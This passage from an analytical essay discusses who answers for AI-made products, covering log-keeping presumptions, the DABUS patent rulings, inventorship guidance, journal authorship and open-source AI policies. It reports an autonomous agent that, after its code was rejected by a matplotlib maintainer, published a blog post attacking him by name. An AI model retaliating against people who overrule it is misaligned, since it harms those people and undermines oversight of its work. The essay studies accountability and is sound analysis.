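In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended a similar rule for new technologies. Producers would have to build in logging where appropriate and proportionate. If the log was missing, or the company refused a victim reasonable access to it, a court would presume the facts the log should have helped the victim prove. The company could still rebut this presumption with other evidence. If the presumption gave the workers the same 90% chance of success, the coating firm would gain nothing by leaving out the log, and the $200,000 review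 would be its cheapest choice.

Current rules are weaker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive creates a presumption against companies that refuse to hand over evidence, but it may not apply to a company that never created any. In American federal courts, a judge can generally tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The duty to preserve records usually begins when a company can expect a lawsuit, so the coating firm would probably escape the presumption if it routinely deleted its logs before anyone fell ill. A presumption therefore works best alongside a clear duty to keep particular records for a fixed time.

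It could still be unfair to a small firm that lost its log in a fire. Allowing other evidence, such as a chemist's dated report, would reduce that risk. Companies might also respond by recording everything and leaving investigators to search through it. That is another reason for the law to specify which entries matter.

### Testing whether outsiders can reconstruct an incident

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks that included the Hugging Face break-in. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case may show how much a court can learn from a developer's records. But one lawsuit can't show how often investigators reach the right answer, because nobody has an independent answer to check theirs against.

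A controlled trial could test whether investigators can trace an AI's output to a human decision. Researchers could stage 60 incidents and record the true cause of each. Some would start with a careless brief, others with a lost instruction, a hidden message from an attacker or a weakness that the developer had known about. Investigators from outside the organisation would receive only the logs and try to identify which decisions led to the harm and who made them.

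Some of the incidents should be ones in which everyone took proper care. Otherwise, investigators who always blame somebody would look more accurate than they are. The researchers could also alter a few logs to see whether anyone notices, and vary the number of agents in the chain.

If investigators usually found the right decision, courts could rely more confidently on fault-based rules. If they often failed even with complete logs, the case for strict liability would be stronger. Giving half the investigators logs with trade secrets and personal details removed would also test how much of that information they need.

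## Does naming a human inventor or author give anyone a duty to answer?

A patent application has to name an inventor, and a scientific paper has to name its authors. If those people also had to answer for the results, the workers in the coating case could start with the patent instead of searching through logs. People who think existing law makes a human responsible can point to these rules, because a firm that wants a patent has to connect its AI system's work to a person. Critics reply that being named brings credit, and sometimes money, but no duty to keep anyone safe.

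### The DABUS cases

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested the patent rules by refusing to name a human inventor. Starting in 2018, he applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, both described in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026). He said that DABUS, an AI system he had built, had devised them without him.

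Thaler lost in the United States because of the statute's wording. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit noted that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which normally means a human being. The Act also requires inventors to swear that they believe they are the original inventor. Thaler had signed that statement on DABUS's behalf.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). Thaler had also argued that he owned the inventions because he owned the machine, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The court replied that an invention isn't a physical thing, so it doesn't pass to the machine's owner as a calf passes to the farmer.

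Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on March 4, 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software law centre. This made final a 2025 ruling that only a natural person's invention can receive a patent. AIPPI's *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* reports that the judges in the 2025 ruling had urged policymakers to debate the question carefully.

South Africa granted Thaler a patent that named DABUS as the inventor. But its patent office checks only whether an application meets the formal requirements, according to Baker McKenzie, so the grant is weak evidence that DABUS was the inventor.

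These courts decided only whether Thaler could have patents. None of them considered who would have to answer if the container hurt somebody.

### Did DABUS invent anything by itself?

The rulings are also poor evidence that an AI system can invent alone. The American patent office chose not to dispute Thaler's account and the British office could not dispute it, so the judges in both countries assumed it was true. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023) contrasts this with the Australian High Court, which was less willing to accept his statements without question.

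Sceptics argue that a person still chooses the problem, supplies the data and recognises a useful answer. In *Human Inventorship in European Patent Law*, Stanková cites one who thinks AI doesn't invent autonomously because it never takes the initiative. Requiring initiative seems too strict, since a chemist who solves a problem her employer assigned is still the inventor.

Stanková's example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found in 2020 with the help of AI. They asked for a compound that would work against the bacterium *E. coli*, and the system searched chemical libraries and ranked halicin highly. Nobody could have predicted or controlled the result. But people defined the problem and had to show in the laboratory that halicin worked.

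Stanková suggests looking at what the humans did instead of measuring the machine's autonomy. This approach also makes sense for responsibility, because a court doesn't need to decide whether the agent was really creative before it finds out whether anyone at the coating firm chose the ingredients.

### What an American inventor has to have thought of

In the United States, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. To qualify under the USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), a person must have had a particular solution in mind, "not just a general goal or research plan". The idea must also be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research.

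The November 2025 guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It replaced guidance from February 2024, under which examiners asked whether a human had made a significant contribution to an AI-assisted invention. That question came from a test for deciding which human collaborators count as joint inventors. The office now considers the test irrelevant when one person works with an AI system, because the system can't be a joint inventor.

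The comparison with laboratory equipment is weak when the system supplies the answer. In 2025, Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported using AI to generate nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics, 22 of which went forward for synthesis and testing. One of them, DN1, worked well against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had set the criteria, but they didn't know DN1's structure until the system produced it. A human colleague who had come up with that structure would have had a good claim to be an inventor.

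The USPTO points out that inventors have always been free to use other people's ideas and help. But the named inventor still has to meet the test of conception, and calling the AI a tool doesn't satisfy that test if no person conceived the invention.

The US patent office rarely finds out when an application names the wrong inventor. It presumes that the people listed are the real inventors, and according to Renner Otto's *Again, the USPTO Comes Out with New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions*, it won't investigate unless the application lists an AI system. The European Patent Office doesn't verify the inventor's identity either, as Stanková notes. A name on a patent therefore shows whom the applicant chose to list, and a court might decide years later that the choice was wrong.

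### Specific prompts and vague ones

The wording of a prompt can help show who conceived an invention, according to advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody reported by Yam News (2026). A researcher might have a strong claim if they gave the AI genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asked for genes that meet specified conditions. A researcher who asked it to find every possible treatment in all the available cancer data would have a much weaker claim, and would need to show creative selection or testing afterwards.

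In the coating case, the brief to find something saleable is about as vague as a prompt can be. Suppose instead that a chemist had told the agent to replace one named solvent with another, at a concentration of 5%, to make the coating dry in under ten minutes. She would have chosen most of the solution herself, leaving the agent only to confirm that it worked.

Many real prompts fall between these. The cancer researcher's instructions are precise, but she still doesn't know which genes the system will find. A law firm suggests in a commentary on Mondaq that a particularly insightful prompt may now be enough to make someone an inventor. That is possible, but the guidance doesn't include this and doesn't bind the courts.

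The model's developer is an even less likely inventor. IPWatchdog's *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors* argues that people who build an AI system to solve one specific problem might count as co-inventors of the solution. This argument relies heavily on guidance that the patent office has since withdrawn, and it wouldn't cover a general-purpose model like the one in the coating case anyway. So the developer would get no credit for the coating, although supporters of strict liability might make it pay for the injuries.

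More importantly, the test of conception has nothing to do with safety. The chemist who specified the solvent could be the inventor without asking whether it harms people's lungs. A toxicologist who spent a week checking the finished formula would be much better placed to answer for it, but she wouldn't be an inventor.

### How one claim could sink a patent

A patent ends with a numbered list of claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from copying. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent.

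Fortress Iron left a Chinese inventor off its deck railing patents and later couldn't find him. American law allows a court to correct such a mistake, but only after everyone concerned has had notice and a hearing. Since that was impossible, the Federal Circuit held the patents invalid in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reports. The court rejected the company's argument that naming at least one true inventor was enough.

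Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. If a lawsuit reveals that an AI system conceived the invention, nobody can correct the patent by adding the system's name, because the law doesn't allow it. If the same rule applied whenever AI conceived just one claim, long patents would be especially vulnerable. Suppose a patent has 15 claims, each with an independent 3% chance of having no human inventor. The chance that at least one has none is

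1 − 0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.37

The rule may not reach that far, though. The missing inventor in the railing case was a human who should have been named on the patents. If an AI system can't be an inventor, a patent that leaves it out arguably hasn't omitted an inventor. American courts also generally judge the validity of each claim separately, so a court might invalidate only the claim that no human conceived.

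### What happens when nobody can get a patent

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. It doesn't give the owner permission to sell the invention, and patent examiners don't test whether it is safe. A new medicine, for example, still needs approval from a drug regulator even if it is patented.

Refusing to patent an undirected invention therefore doesn't keep it off the market. The coating firm could still sell its formula without naming an inventor. Its competitors could sell it too, so a refusal might even expose more workers to a harmful coating.

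A refusal could make dangerous products less profitable and so discourage some firms from developing them. But it would discourage safe products equally, because the rule depends on who had the idea, regardless of what the product does.

Firms might also keep their inventions secret. Outside chemists can normally read the formula in a patent application after 18 months, when the application becomes public. Nixon Peabody advises companies to consider trade secrets when an invention has no clear human inventor. American workplace rules let a manufacturer leave the exact identity of a secret ingredient off a safety sheet, although it must still describe the known hazards and disclose the identity to a treating doctor in an emergency. If nobody has studied the ingredient, the sheet may list no hazards for it.

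Thaler made a version of this argument, and the Federal Circuit called it speculative. The argument is probably weaker for coatings than for manufacturing methods, because a competitor can buy a coating and analyse it.

The other temptation is to exaggerate what a person did. Suppose a patent on the coating is worth $3 million and keeping the formula secret is worth $1 million. A dishonest firm could name a manager as the inventor. If there were a 20% chance that a court would discover this and leave the firm with nothing, the patent would be worth

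0.8 × $3,000,000 = $2,400,000

If penalties are ignored, the firm would do better to lie unless the chance of discovery was above two-thirds. But a deliberately false statement in an inventor's declaration is a crime in the United States, and Sterne Kessler, a law firm, warns that a company that knowingly names the wrong people risks a finding of inequitable conduct, which makes a patent unenforceable.

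A false declaration could accidentally give the injured workers some help, because their lawyers would know to start by questioning the manager who swore to inventing the coating. But swearing to have invented something doesn't make a person liable for the injuries it causes. The workers would still have to show that the manager or the firm was careless, or that the coating was a defective product.

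Stanková would have the European authorities treat human inventorship as an implicit part of the existing patent requirements, and would make applicants disclose more about it. Some American patent lawyers would instead let the owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. The workers might lose little from this, because the owner is usually a company, which is more likely than an individual inventor to have the money to compensate them.

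### Authors who answer for their papers

Authorship comes closer to creating a duty to answer. Many medical journals follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require every author to accept accountability for the work and help investigate and resolve questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it. The committee excludes AI tools from authorship because they can't take that responsibility.

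These rules largely meet Kun's test of accountability. An editor can question the authors and correct or retract the paper if their answers are poor, and a university can investigate them. But the authors' duty to answer concerns whether the paper is true. If a firm reads an accurate paper about a new compound and sprays the compound on a factory floor without testing it, the authors haven't broken any rule of authorship.

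Even within those limits, being named doesn't always make someone fully responsible. In 2002, a committee found that the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön had fabricated data in a series of celebrated papers, but it cleared his co-authors of misconduct. Co-authors often understand only their own part of the work, and someone who adds an AI system's results to a paper may understand even less.

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which appeared in June 2026. According to The Next Web, the declaration advises mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, remain personally responsible for the correctness of their results and refuse authorship to AI systems. In *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications describes taking responsibility for the work as a way of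 affirming that authorship is human.

Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. By then, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

OpenAI's practice at least names a party that can correct a mistake and be sued, but a reader with a question doesn't know which person understands the proof. Anthropic's practice may be more honest about where the idea came from, but nobody can penalize Claude, so the company has to answer in its place. Either company could fix this by also naming an employee who has agreed to answer questions.

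The stakes are lower for a proof that a computer has checked, because its correctness no longer depends on anyone's reputation. But someone still has to make sure earlier mathematicians get the credit they deserve.

### Code that nobody stands behind

Open-source software projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to decide what a named contributor is responsible for. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six open-source organisations. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building software, has one of the strictest. Contributors must read all AI-generated code before asking others to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about it. Under the policy, the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable".

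This does more than a patent office does, because reviewers can find out whether the contributor understands the work. A contributor who can't explain the code has failed, even if their name is on it.

Only LLVM and matplotlib, a charting library, had rules that explicitly covered agents acting on their own. The other four organisations made "the contributor" responsible without considering that there might be no human contributor.

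In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected it two days later because the project bans autonomous agents from contributing. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of insecurity.

It also sent code to SymPy, a mathematics library whose policy covered only humans using AI tools. One contributor wrote that with an agent, "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment to close the gap, but the project hadn't adopted it by May.

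Matplotlib's rule protected its code but not Shambaugh. The maintainers could reject the agent's work, ban the account, or report it to GitHub, which hosts the code. They couldn't make whoever was running the agent explain the attack. Denying an AI system credit therefore doesn't remove the need to identify its operator.

Requiring a human name also doesn't reduce reviewers' workload, and none of the six policies limits how much a contributor can submit. The software project curl stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after reports rose to about eight times the normal rate. Manita and Amari write that none of the new reports were valid, compared with more than 15% previously.

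The three kinds of name carry rather different promises:

| Name | What the person promises | What can happen if the promise is false | Does it cover harm to users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor on an American patent | To be an original inventor | The patent may fail, and a deliberate lie is a crime | No |
| Author in a medical journal | To help resolve doubts about the paper | Correction, retraction or an investigation | Only if the harm comes from false findings |
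| Contributor to LLVM | To have read the code and be able to explain it | Reviewers can reject the code | Partly, because reviewers may find dangerous flaws |

### When credit and blame come apart

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that generative AI creates an asymmetry between credit and blame. A person who uses AI to write a good essay may deserve little credit, because the system did most of the work. But if the essay contains a harmful falsehood, they may deserve full blame for publishing it without checking.

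This is plausible because people usually earn credit through skill or effort, but can deserve blame just for neglecting a duty. The coating firm's managers showed no skill in chemistry by telling an agent to find something saleable, but they were still careless to release the result without a review.

The same asymmetry exists without AI. A publisher gets no literary credit for a novel but can be sued if the novel libels someone. So the argument doesn't show that AI needs a new theory of responsibility, only that deciding who deserves the patent doesn't settle who should answer for the invention.

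The asymmetry also doesn't help with Matthias's hardest cases, where everyone was careful. It makes careless people easier to blame, but if the managers had paid for a thorough review that found nothing, they would deserve little credit for the formula and no blame for the injuries.

A chemist who supervises an AI agent might get no credit when its products succeed and all the blame when one fails, which would give good chemists reason to refuse the job. Employers could partly solve this by rewarding supervision, for example by paying chemists when they stop a dangerous formula.

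Companies often benefit from keeping the profits and blaming the machine. But a firm that tells the patent office its AI is only a tool would look inconsistent if it told a court that the AI had acted on its own. California's AB 316 already rules out the second argument.

### A patent that comes with a safety duty

Lawmakers could attach a duty to the naming of a person. For example, they could let the owner of an AI-made product patent it without a human inventor, but only if the owner names someone who has checked it for foreseeable dangers. The owner would be liable to anyone injured because the check was careless, and would lose the patent if the check never took place.

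With the earlier numbers, the coating firm could then pay $200,000 for a review and gain a patent worth $3 million, instead of a trade secret worth $1 million. Competitors would have a reason to expose a false statement, since that would free them to sell the coating. They usually have more money for lawyers than injured workers do.

The rule wouldn't apply to a firm that chose to keep its invention secret, or to one whose product wasn't worth patenting. Patent examiners also know little about toxicology, so they would mostly have to trust the owner's statement. And a firm might name a junior chemist with no power to stop the sale, so the duty to pay should fall on the company.

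A government could try the rule on one type of product for a few years and compare it with similar products not covered by the rule. It could check whether firms find more dangers before sale, whether injured people identify a responsible company sooner, and whether more firms turn to secrecy. If firms only added a signature and sold the same products, critics would be right that the name is a formality.

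Journals could run a cheaper test by randomly assigning papers that rely heavily on AI to three groups. In the first, authors would submit as they do now. In the second, one author would sign a statement accepting responsibility for the AI's work. In the third, one author would sign the same statement and also have to answer a reviewer's questions about that work in person. Independent experts would then recheck a sample from each group. If the signature made no difference but the questions reduced errors, LLVM's rule would be a better model than a byline.
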